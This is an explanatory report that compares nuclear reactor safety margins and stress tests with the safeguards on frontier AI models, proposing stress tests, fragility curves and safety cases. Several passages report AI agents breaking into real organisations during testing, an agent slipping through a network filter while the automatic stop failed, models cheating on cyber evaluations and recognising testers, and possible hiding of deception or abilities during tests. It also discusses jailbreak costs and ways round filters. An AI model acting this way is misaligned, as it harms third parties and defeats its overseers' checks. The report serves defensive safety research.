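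Warning the victims was slower than stopping the tests. Anthropic identified all three break-ins on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it was still trying to reach one of them. A reactor's operator knows in advance which towns lie downwind, but an AI developer may have to work out from its logs which organisations were harmed and then find someone at each who will answer. A contact list agreed beforehand would cover large platforms, but not a small company whose name matches that of a fictional target.

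Software makers are the other group that has to act quickly. While testing its sandboxes, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw, more than seven months after the fix. Systems that depended on the released version remained exposed in the meantime.

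The companies' own emergency planning has advanced further than any public planning visible in these cases. OpenAI had an AI safety incident response plan before July, but in June its responders treated the agents' behaviour as a matter for the on-call security staff, and in early July the managers responsible for incidents did not grasp its significance. In August the company was adding rules on which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run or tell the victims. It was also building a mechanism to end a test if nobody answers an alert. The September failure is a reason to rehearse these arrangements on a live run, including what to do if the automatic stop fails.

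## Arguments for and against the comparison with reactors

Nuclear operators rehearse their emergency plans, and AI companies can do the same with few changes. The nuclear methods for finding cliff edges and measuring margins may not transfer as well, because a reactor changes slowly and stays in one place, while strangers use, attack and sometimes copy frontier models.

### Published comparisons

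As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the term "cliff edge" to AI capability thresholds. The closest is *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), by two specialists in critical systems such as flight controls. It suggests that AI safety frameworks could use design basis events and "design basis threats", the equivalent for attackers. It also describes resilience beyond the design basis, which covers threats that people know about but dismiss as well as threats nobody has thought of. TEPCO's 15.7-metre wave was a dismissed threat. The paper does not connect these terms to capability thresholds or discuss how close a system might be to failing.

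They also draw on aviation, where they say no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to build a system to its specification. They attribute the accidents to wrong requirements, as in the 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Daiichi fits this pattern because the plant met its licensed flood height, which was too low. An AI developer could likewise follow its framework perfectly and still fail because it assumed the wrong attacker.

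Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, took three principles from nuclear defence in depth: layers should be independent, differ in design and have backups. Their example of a near miss is a nuclear bomb that fell from a disintegrating American aircraft over North Carolina in 1961. The break-up and fall defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

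But they advised against copying the nuclear model directly and preferred cybersecurity as a model, since its defenders also face changing systems and determined opponents. That is a sensible choice for everyday protection. Cybersecurity also partly resembles nuclear practice, because security engineers often plan as if an intruder is already inside. The stress tests also considered coping time.

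### Reactor physics and failure records

An engineer can calculate how long a reactor core will last without cooling from its decay heat and the surrounding water. Nobody can calculate a model's abilities this way before training it, or work out which requests will get past its refusals. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) contrast this with nuclear power in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI. They write that running a plant legally takes such deep understanding and so many redundant protections that staff can often recover from several unprecedented failures. An AI developer can only estimate the distance to a cliff edge by testing, and the edge may lie between two of the points tested.

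The contrast is real, but decay heat is the part of a reactor's safety margin that is easy to analyse. Floods and earthquakes proved much harder in the stress tests, and nobody derived the height of the 2011 tsunami from first principles.

Reactor operators do not need a detailed picture of the core at every moment. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity define a protection envelope within which the plant is safe. A simple separate system, which they call a guard, can act when a reading leaves the envelope. They want similar guards around AI models, and liken relying on adjustments to the model itself to letting a fox guard the henhouse.

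A guard could limit the addresses an AI agent can contact and the amount of data it can send. Such a guard needs careful checking, since the agent in OpenAI's September incident found a gap in the network filter. The idea works less well for biological advice, because no measurement of a conversation marks the point at which it becomes dangerous, whereas fuel fails at a known temperature.

Reactor engineers also have decades of records on their equipment. They can grade a protection by its safety integrity level (SIL), which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses as an example of a proper risk threshold. A SIL 1 protection fails 1 to 10 per cent of the times it has to act, and a SIL 3 protection fails 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the time. Anthropic's first filters let through 4.4 per cent of a fixed set of attack prompts, which would put them at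 SIL 1.

AI developers can run far more trials than reactor operators can. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. A plant that starts its emergency diesel generator once a month would need 250 years to run that many, and 100 plants with the same generator would need two and a half. An AI developer can run 3,000 attack prompts in an afternoon. However, those prompts represent old attacks, so they are a weaker guide to future failures than the generator's past starts, which closely resemble its next one.

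A failure rate also means less when an attacker chooses how often to test the protection. A nuclear plant may need a protection once in 100 years, but someone attacking an AI model's filter can make 1,000 attempts in a day.

Redundancy also works differently in AI systems than in reactors. Ee and colleagues note that hardware fails at rates engineers can estimate, while software faults are systematic. A second identical pump helps when the first breaks down at random, but a second copy of a filter makes the same mistakes as the first. Developers therefore need filters that work differently from one another. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such diversity improves reliability, but warn that diverse systems may not fail independently and that the benefit is hard to measure.

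For the worst accidents, reactor records are thin as well, and the stress tests did without failure rates.

### Attackers who adapt

A 1-metre margin above the design flood gives some protection against every storm in a given year, but a filter's margin may last only until someone has studied the filter. Collman and colleagues write that, against a strong optimiser, a defence that covers 99 per cent of the weak points can succeed just 1 per cent of the time.

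For deliberate attacks, the right comparison is with nuclear security rather than nuclear safety, because nuclear security has always dealt with thieves and saboteurs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes its traditional approach as "guns, gates and guards", with cybersecurity added more recently. Security planners specify an opponent to defend against, much as safety planners specify a flood height. The line between the two fields has also moved. According to Liu, a civil engineer at the reactor company Candu Energy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 forced nuclear engineers to consider aircraft impact among accidents beyond the design basis.

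A safeguard's margin against an attacker depends on how much effort the attacker will spend. If a safeguard takes a skilled person seven hours to break, it has a safety factor of seven against an attacker who gives up after one hour, but is five times too weak against one who will spend 35 hours. A stated margin is therefore meaningful only for a specified attacker, and it no longer holds once someone publishes a faster method.

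Attackers also make openness riskier. European regulators could publish the flood level at which a plant would fail, because publishing it does not make a flood more likely. Case Lackner and Kara, whose study grew out of workshops funded by an AI industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warn that an AI model might search a nuclear plant's safety analyses for unexamined assumptions or common-cause failures. A published list of an AI company's cliff edges would help attackers in the same way. The company could give the full analysis to a regulator or an independent reviewer and publish only the conclusions, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever reviewed it.

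### Rising ability and travelling copies

A reactor's licence fixes its maximum power, and the operator needs the regulator's approval to raise it. A model's ability can rise after release without anyone's approval, so a margin measured at release can shrink even if the developer changes nothing. Collman and colleagues therefore call test results a lower bound on ability and criticise frameworks that treat them as an upper bound.

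Reactor margins also shrink, when geologists revise a hazard estimate or equipment ages, and the nuclear industry addresses this with a safety review every ten years. That interval is far too long for AI. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated for cyber tasks, ten years would contain 25 doublings. In a joint report on using AI in nuclear plants, quoted by MeriTalk, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes. An AI developer can still review a model at intervals, provided that new tools or a jump in test scores also trigger a review.

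Ee and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, also argue that defence in depth suits reactors partly because operators can return a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down. A hosted model may be safer than a reactor in this respect. Units 1 to 3 at Daiichi shut down correctly, but decay heat still melted their cores. Once a developer stops the servers, a hosted model can give no more answers, although people keep the answers they have already received.

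That advantage disappears when someone copies the weights. Planners can draw an evacuation zone around a plant because it stays in one place, but they can't do this for a file. Stolen nuclear material is a closer parallel, and Case Lackner and Kara call access to such material the main obstacle for a terrorist group trying to build a crude bomb. The strictest international category for protecting it starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium. Unlike stolen plutonium, copied weights leave nothing missing for guards to notice, and the thief can duplicate them at will.

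This difference strengthens the case for looking for cliff edges, since few things at a reactor change so completely in a single step.

### General-purpose use

Regulators can list most of the events that might start a reactor accident, such as earthquakes, floods, pipe breaks and lost power. Ee and colleagues add that reactor accidents tend to follow a standard course, from a melting core to a release of radioactive material. By contrast, millions of people use a general-purpose AI model for purposes its developer never considered. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could list a set of design basis events for AI that covers enough of the possibilities. If they are right, a safety margin against the listed events would leave out an unknown share of the danger.

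One answer is the reasoning behind FLEX, which applies no matter what cut the power. A developer can likewise assume that its filters have failed without knowing which attack defeated them. It can do this for each of its protections because there are only a few, even though the possible attacks are unlimited.

This works for protections that a developer has, but it does not reveal a harm that nobody has built a protection against. Collman and colleagues compare developers to people crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they cannot yet detect. They find that company frameworks largely lack the third. They report that the petroleum industry investigates incidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into documented ones. AI companies could use the break-ins of 2026 in the same way, but only for dangers that have already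 produced a near miss.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose studying representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones. They worry about minor harms that become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale, such as poor information that erodes trust in institutions. These harms may well matter more than any cliff edge, but an assessment of margins would miss them because they build up gradually rather than at an edge.

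### Failures that nobody sees

Misuse of an AI model may be harder to detect than a reactor accident. The explosions at Daiichi were seen around the world, and although Soviet officials said nothing about Chernobyl for two days, radiation detectors in Sweden revealed the accident. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may leave no trace outside the developer's logs, or none at all if the model runs on their own computer. The coping time may then run out before anyone knows it has started.

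Even after a disaster, people may not agree that a model caused it. Reddy, a commentator on AI policy, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance and liability for nuclear accidents, worked because the path from a reactor failure to the harm was easy to trace. If a model contributed to a biological attack through several intermediate steps, a court would find it much harder to establish cause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says one chief executive told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate (NDTV, 2026). This reasoning assumes that everybody could recognise the cause of the disaster.

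Reactors do have failures that nobody sees. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. The intake sensors at Onagawa were a hidden failure until the wave came. Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing idle equipment. If a device fails silently λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years, it is out of action for a fraction of the time of roughly

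U ≈ λT / 2

A device that fails once in ten years is out of action about 5 per cent of the time if it is tested yearly and about 0.4 per cent if it is tested monthly. The case for frequent testing applies equally to AI. Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' chats for about eleven months. A monthly test with a harmless trigger phrase on each group of accounts would probably have revealed this within weeks.

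Unlike a valve, a model can learn to hide its failures. The same engineer warns that if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may also train it to conceal deception that would otherwise have been evident. Collman and colleagues similarly stress that a reactor cannot subvert its own inspection. No nuclear method solves this problem, so developers have to rely on protections that work even if the model's test results are false.

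Reporting rules help with failures that at least one company has seen. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power and aviation as "security-critical" sectors and proposes a legal duty to report incidents that occur after deployment. A law limited to those incidents would miss several of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing or training, before any deployment.

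### Objections to borrowing the vocabulary

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to AI developers using the language of safety engineering without its substance. They argue that terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" suggest compliance with demanding standards, while companies have changed what the terms mean. A safety case should show that a system, in a defined use, meets a limit set by someone other than the developer. They also hold that nobody can assess safety "in general", just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle.

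The objection to nuclear parallels concerns the arms race with the Soviet Union and has little bearing on reactors. The point about context applies directly. A reviewer can't test a claim that a model has a large margin, but can test a claim that a hosted model, with its filters off, still fails to guide a novice through a specified laboratory task. One risk of borrowing reactor terms is that a company could announce a "margin" it never measured.

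They also ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of ordinary life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. AI companies now both estimate the risks of their systems and decide how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Nuclear power is an imperfect model here too, since TEPCO recalculated its own tsunami height estimates for years without a review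 by the regulator.

### Which lessons carry over

The safety case came from the nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in Britain in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby add "defeaters" to each argument in a safety case. These are explicit doubts that the author must either refute or openly accept as remaining risk. They would have helped at Daiichi, because TEPCO could not have refuted the possibility of a large earthquake off Fukushima and would have had to accept that risk in writing. An AI developer would have to do the same for the possibility that a model was holding back its abilities during tests, which it could not refute either.

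| Nuclear lesson | Does it carry over? | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that a protection has failed and work out what follows | Yes | Needs no failure rate and no theory of the model |
| Look for whatever several protections share | Yes | Shared servers and filters with the same blind spot play the part of the flooded basement |
| Test idle protections | Yes | Developers can do it more often and more cheaply |
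| Take interim measures while experts disagree | Yes | Developers already do this when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability |
| Define a design basis | Changed | Name an attacker's skill, money and time |
| Keep identical spares | Changed | Use safeguards that work differently |
| Review the plant every ten years | Changed | Review when abilities, tools or attacks change |
| Write a safety case | Changed | Limit it to one use and one form of access |
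| Publish where the cliff edges are | Changed | Show the details to a trusted reviewer |
| Multiply failure rates to find the overall risk | No, against attackers | Attackers choose the number of attempts and seek out weak points |
| Plan for hazards by how many years separate them | No | No long record exists, and the hazard changes within months |
| Rely on distance and evacuation | No | Copies and answers travel anywhere |

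Collman and colleagues would object that the table makes too little use of numbers. They want developers to put a figure on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then update it. The ExxonMobil engineer's example from spaceflight supports them. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, while the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 per cent. The limit did not make the rockets safer, but because NASA published it, anyone can see the gap. A developer's estimate would probably be less accurate, and it would be a poor reason to approve a release. But if the developer published it, critics would have a definite statement to check of how much danger the company believes it is accepting.

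## Methods for assessing an AI system's margin to failure

Before a developer can publish how much danger it accepts, it must determine how far its system is from failing. The European stress tests did this for reactors without using failure rates, and researchers have since published proposals for parts of an AI equivalent. The procedure below combines those parts, based on the nuclear method. No company or regulator appears to have carried it out in full.

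### A stress test of an AI deployment

1. The developer chooses one model, one form of access and one kind of harm, and names the attacker's skill, money and time.
2. Staff check that every safeguard is running for every group of accounts, since a filter that someone has left switched off has no margin.
3. They assume that the model is more able than their tests indicated, and raise the assumed ability in increments: to the threshold, then to two, four and eight times that level.
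4. At each level they assume that an attacker has defeated one safeguard, however unlikely that seems, then another, and then several together. They begin with safeguards that share a server, training data or an on-call team.
5. For each case they record what still prevents harm, how long it would hold, and how long staff would need to notice and respond.
6. Where the response takes longer than the time available, they report a cliff edge, what would remove it, and a deadline for doing so.

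Reactor operators could calculate the effects of a higher flood, but simulating a more capable model is less straightforward. Testers can switch off the filters, allow far more tokens and give the model the best available tools. They can also give it hints where it gets stuck, or have a specialist correct its answers before a novice sees them. These tests don't reproduce a future model, but they can reveal which protections work only because the present model makes mistakes.

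The same steps apply to a model in training, where the safeguards are the sandbox, the network filter, the monitoring and the automatic stop. In OpenAI's September incident, the network filter and the automatic stop both failed. If staff had taken the fourth step beforehand, they would have had to ask what would happen if both failed.

### A sudden loss of safeguards, worked through

The published work closest to this procedure is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Redwood Research, UK AISI and other institutions. They imagined a developer whose model could help novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. They simulated many novices starting projects at different times, then assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. With their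 example settings, the yearly risk passed the developer's limit three months later. The developer had promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access, so it had two months to spare.

The simulation keeps the model's ability fixed, and raising it in steps locates a second cliff edge. Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling of ability halves the three months, first to 45 days and then to about 22. The one-month response becomes too slow once the model is three times as able as it is now. If ability doubles every four months, that point is just over six months away, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are now.

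The table applies the method to an imaginary hosted model at its present ability. The three-month figure comes from the simulation, and the other times are invented.

| Assumed failure | What still prevents harm | Time available | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Filters and monitoring | Long | Days | No edge |
| Filters, through a published bypass; biological misuse | Slow laboratory work | 3 months | 3 days | No edge |
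| Filters, through a published bypass; hacking | The victims' own security | 1 day | 3 days | Edge; reserve hacking functions for verified users |
| Filters and monitoring, through one disguise | Slow laboratory work | 3 months | Unknown, since nothing raises an alert | Edge; add a different kind of check and pay for reports of bypasses |
| Secrecy of the weights | Slow laboratory work and outside defences | 3 months | No response can recover the copy | Edge; only measures taken beforehand help |

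The same bypass can have two different results, depending on how quickly the attacker can use the answers. Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach does not work for harms that follow within days, and they leave that problem open. The boiling-water reactors that overheat within 40 minutes of a blackout posed the same problem. Both cases need protection that is in place before the failure.

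### Four margins that testers can measure

Each margin is a difference between two quantities, and a tester needs both.

| Margin | Unit | What it compares | When it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Doublings, or months of progress | The threshold and the best result with filters off and a generous budget | The highest plausible result reaches the threshold |
| Attacker effort | Skilled hours, dollars or computing | The effort that a reusable bypass takes and the effort that the named attacker would spend | The attacker can afford the search, or someone publishes the bypass |
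| Detection and repair | Days | The time until harm and the time to notice and fix the failure | The repair takes longer |
| Matching elsewhere | Months | The lag before equally able open weights appear and the time defenders need | Such weights are public, or someone has stolen the developer's |

These margins cannot be added together. Seven hours of jailbreak resistance do not protect against a thief who has the weights, and a capability margin of several months is irrelevant once the model has passed the threshold.

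Outsiders can measure some margins without the developer's help. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated what it costs to find an attack by running several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack that was universal in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

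FAR.AI calls its results a floor. The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert adjustment produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. So $14,000 is evidence of a margin against amateurs with ready-made tools, but not against a funded team. Assessing the margins for ability and for detection and repair requires information that only the developer has, such as how the model behaves without filters and the records of its alerts.

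### Lead time from an alert to a threshold

For the margin in ability, the practical question is whether the developer can finish its safeguards in time. If ability grows by steady doublings, the time between an alert level and the threshold is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ alert level)

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at tasks that take a person 32 hours and its alert at 8 hours, two doublings below. With a doubling time of four months, the alert comes eight months before the threshold, so safeguards that take six months to build can be finished with two months to spare. With the 89-day doubling time in METR's January 2026 table, the alert comes 178 days before the threshold, a few days short of the six months needed.

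Task length is a proxy for dangerous ability here. The main company frameworks do not set thresholds in hours, and a model that can handle software tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous in biology.

The formula also assumes that someone notices on the day the model reaches the alert level. If the developer tests every three months, the model may have passed that level almost three months earlier. The table shows the effect for an alert at a quarter of the threshold and six months of work on safeguards.

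| Doubling time | Lead time | Left after six months' work | Left if tests are also three months apart | Alert level that would just cover both, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 10 months | 7 months | 46% |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 3.4 months | About 12 days | 27% |
| 4 months | 8 months | 2 months | 1 month short | 21% |
| 89 days | 178 days | About 5 days short | About 3 months short | 12% |

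In December 2025, AISI reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, it had found that task length in its cyber tests was doubling faster than before and that recent models were above the earlier trend. A developer that needed nine months' warning and assumed an eight-month doubling time would have set its alert at 46 per cent of the threshold. If the true doubling time was 89 days, that alert would have given it only 3.3 months.

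Weak elicitation also reduces the lead. With AISI's larger token budget, models could complete tasks about seven times as long, a gain of 2.8 doublings, or 11 months at four months per doubling. An alert set at a quarter of the threshold and based on the smaller budget would come about three months after the model had crossed the threshold. The formula gives no protection if ability jumps. Developers can therefore gain more from finishing safeguards before the alert than from refining the alert level, because finished safeguards do not depend on the doubling time.

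### What a fragility curve over attacker effort would need

A fragility curve for a safeguard would show how its probability of failure changes with the effort spent attacking it. Most tests report a single point on this curve, the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. In an example from *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, but a test that allows ten attempts scores both as completely broken.

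They came close to drawing such a curve by attacking ten open models with up to 8 billion weights and plotting the share of successful attacks against the computing used. In one family of models, an automated search that needs access to the weights took 20 times as much computing against the model with 7 billion weights as against the one with 0.5 billion, while ready-made prompts took only 2.8 times as much. On the larger model, the search needed about 17 times as much computing as the ready-made prompts to succeed on half of the requests, so a curve for the search alone would have greatly overstated the margin. For a single model, the computing needed also varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm.

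This is a good way to compare attacks, but these small models had no separate filters, and each attack was limited to ten queries. Measuring only computing also leaves out the attacker's working time, which was the largest part of the effort in AISI's expert tests.

A usable curve for a hosted frontier model would need more than this:

- **A definition of failure.** Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives.
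- **A common scale of effort.** Hours, dollars and computing rank attacks differently, so the scale has to suit the named attacker.
- **Many attackers of that kind**, including those who give up.
- **A new curve for each change** in the model, the filters or the publicly known attacks.

Testers who fail to break a safeguard matter because their hours also show how long it held. Suppose ten testers each get 40 hours. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and seven do not. The successful testers took 20 hours on average, but all ten together spent 340 hours, or about 113 hours per success. Using 113 hours as the expected time to break the safeguard assumes that an attacker's chance of success stays the same from hour to hour. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats attack testing this way, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of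 a trial.

Measuring the whole curve of attack success against number of attempts is too expensive, so testers extrapolate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small number of attempts to predict how many an attacker would need to succeed on, say, 90 per cent of harmful requests. Two models that fail equally often on the first attempt can require very different numbers of attempts to reach that level. The study left out the most expensive frontier models because of cost, although their developers would have the most use for the method.

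The median of such a curve can be misleading. Suppose half of all skilled attackers need more than 40 hours to find a bypass, and attackers differ widely, with a β of 1.0 for randomness and 0.7 for uncertainty. By the HCLPF formula used for reactor pumps, the developer could rely on only about 2.4 hours. Even if the 40-hour median were certain, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one of 100 people spending four hours each would find a bypass, which others could use if the finder published it.

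The formula also imposes a smooth shape on the curve. *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (Sudret, Mai and Konakli, 2014) tested this shape on a simulated three-storey steel building. Curves fitted with the formula differed significantly from curves fitted without assuming any shape. A smooth curve probably suits safeguards less well than buildings, because the effort an attack takes can fall from hours to minutes on the day someone posts a method online.

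### From attacker effort to risk

A developer that knows a bypass takes 40 hours still doesn't know whether that is enough. Clymer and colleagues answer this with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. The expected yearly harm R is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the AI system gives the harm it adds. Safeguards reduce p(t) by making every project take longer.

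Suppose a project that uses 200 answers from a model takes 100 days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes half a day per answer. With safeguards, the project takes 200 days. If half of those who try would persist for 100 days but only a tenth for 200, the safeguards reduce the expected harm by four-fifths. A universal jailbreak that takes two days to find cuts the project to 102 days, and almost all of the expected harm returns.

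To measure the cost per answer, the hypothetical developer pays a team to attack the safeguards and records how many requests each member fulfils over time. Banning the team's accounts would slow the experiment, so the testers tell members when they would have been banned and add the time a separate team needed to open a new account. The developer can then remove one safeguard from the calculation at a time, as the stress test requires.

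*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should model the whole path from a dangerous capability to the harm. It treats scores on capability tests as inputs to such a model, because a score leaves out the attacker, the target and the steps between them. One tool it suggests is the event tree, a diagram that starts from one failure and branches at each later protection, depending on whether that protection works.

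A stress test is an event tree without probabilities, in which the analyst follows the branches where protections fail. Adding probabilities turns it into a risk estimate, if the analyst accounts for protections that fail together. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates.

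### Safety cases as a record of margin

A safety case can state how much margin a system has and when the case expires. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where scope means the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch, the scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and software, and for some further training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

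Many early safety cases for AI are likely to rest on the argument that the model is unable to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument as a proof of concept and describes its details as significantly uncertain. This kind of argument fails completely once a model reaches the capability threshold. Unless the developer has already written a separate argument about safeguards, its assurance has a cliff edge at the threshold, even if the danger rises smoothly.

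The example by Clymer and colleagues covers that next stage. It claims that the tests bound the risk one month ahead even if the safeguards suddenly stop working, and that the developer can correct the deployment within that month. Together these claims amount to a margin, and a reviewer can challenge either one. One of the supporting claims already needs a new argument. In May 2025 the researchers held that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing, but AISI has since reported an agent that identified its testers and models that cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

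The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a more general five-step process. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular reassessment, and judge whether all this is sufficient. The process excludes security against theft of the model, so a stress test has to cover theft separately.

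The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes thresholds for the measured strength of safeguards, so that a developer would have a minimum level of protection to maintain as well as a capability level to watch for. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends specifying how requirements rise as a model becomes more capable within the same tier. Under a single threshold, a model barely past it can receive the same protection as one far past it. It also recommends a separate report for each major form of access, because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

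### Who should run the tests, and how often

The developer has to do most of the work, as reactor operators did, because it holds the model without safeguards, the logs and the weights. It also has the strongest interest in a favourable result. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the attack team has no shares in the company and earns large sums for getting past the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible division of work, in which regulators require the modelling, developers do it, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

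Government institutes could take the role that foreign experts had in the European peer review, since British and American testers have already examined Kimi K3 together. They could also keep the detailed list of edges from attackers. But the institutes test by agreement with the companies, and reviewers who depend on an invitation may hesitate to criticise, as METR found. A legal right of access would help. Buhl and colleagues point out that regulators would also need enough capacity to review the cases.

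Tests must be no further apart than the lead time minus the time needed to build safeguards, which is two months in the four-month example. Some events should trigger an extra test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions giving customers a way to train the model further, and outside developments such as new agent software or new ways around safeguards.

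A red team should keep attacking the safeguards for as long as the model is on sale. Clymer and colleagues would let the team search for months, watch social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. They also recommend drills before release, in which staff practise responding to a new bypass. Without drills, the response time is only an estimate, and the margin for detection and repair depends directly on it.

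### False precision, missing scenarios and empty formalities

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Replacing each guess with a pessimistic one could make tests too cautious, and they fear that such tests will end up "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets an illustrative limit of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. No test of an AI system could come near to confirming such a figure.

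A developer can reduce the false precision by reporting which assumption would change the conclusion if it were wrong. In the simulated jailbreak, the conclusion holds as long as the three-month figure does not fall below one month. Reviewers can judge whether a threefold error is plausible more easily than they can judge a probability.

Missing scenarios are harder to handle, since the analyst still has to choose which harms to consider. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with a stand-in task that is especially easy, or close to harmless uses. If users cannot get the model to do that task, they probably cannot get it to do worse things in the same category. This assumes that safeguards treat the whole category alike. AISI found that one model's safeguards held for hours on biology requests but 10 minutes on others, which is a reason to keep the categories narrow.

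Bloomfield and Rushby consider threats beyond the design basis much harder to prepare for than those within it, and recommend designing for recovery as well as prevention. A stress test can cover recovery by having the developer explain, for each failure, how it would warn victims and restore a safe service. Few of the 2026 responses showed this kind of preparation.

The tests may also become a formality. Critics have long said that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The European reviewers also encountered false assurance when countries simply asserted that margins existed. Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and they separate what a test measured from what its author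 wants to conclude. A test can measure that attackers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but the conclusion that novices cannot find one needs further argument.

They also suggest counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. A company could pay a reviewer to write one before each major release. Unlike the European tests, the stress test itself should have consequences that the developer sets in advance. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer must restrict access if it cannot otherwise keep the estimated risk below the limit.
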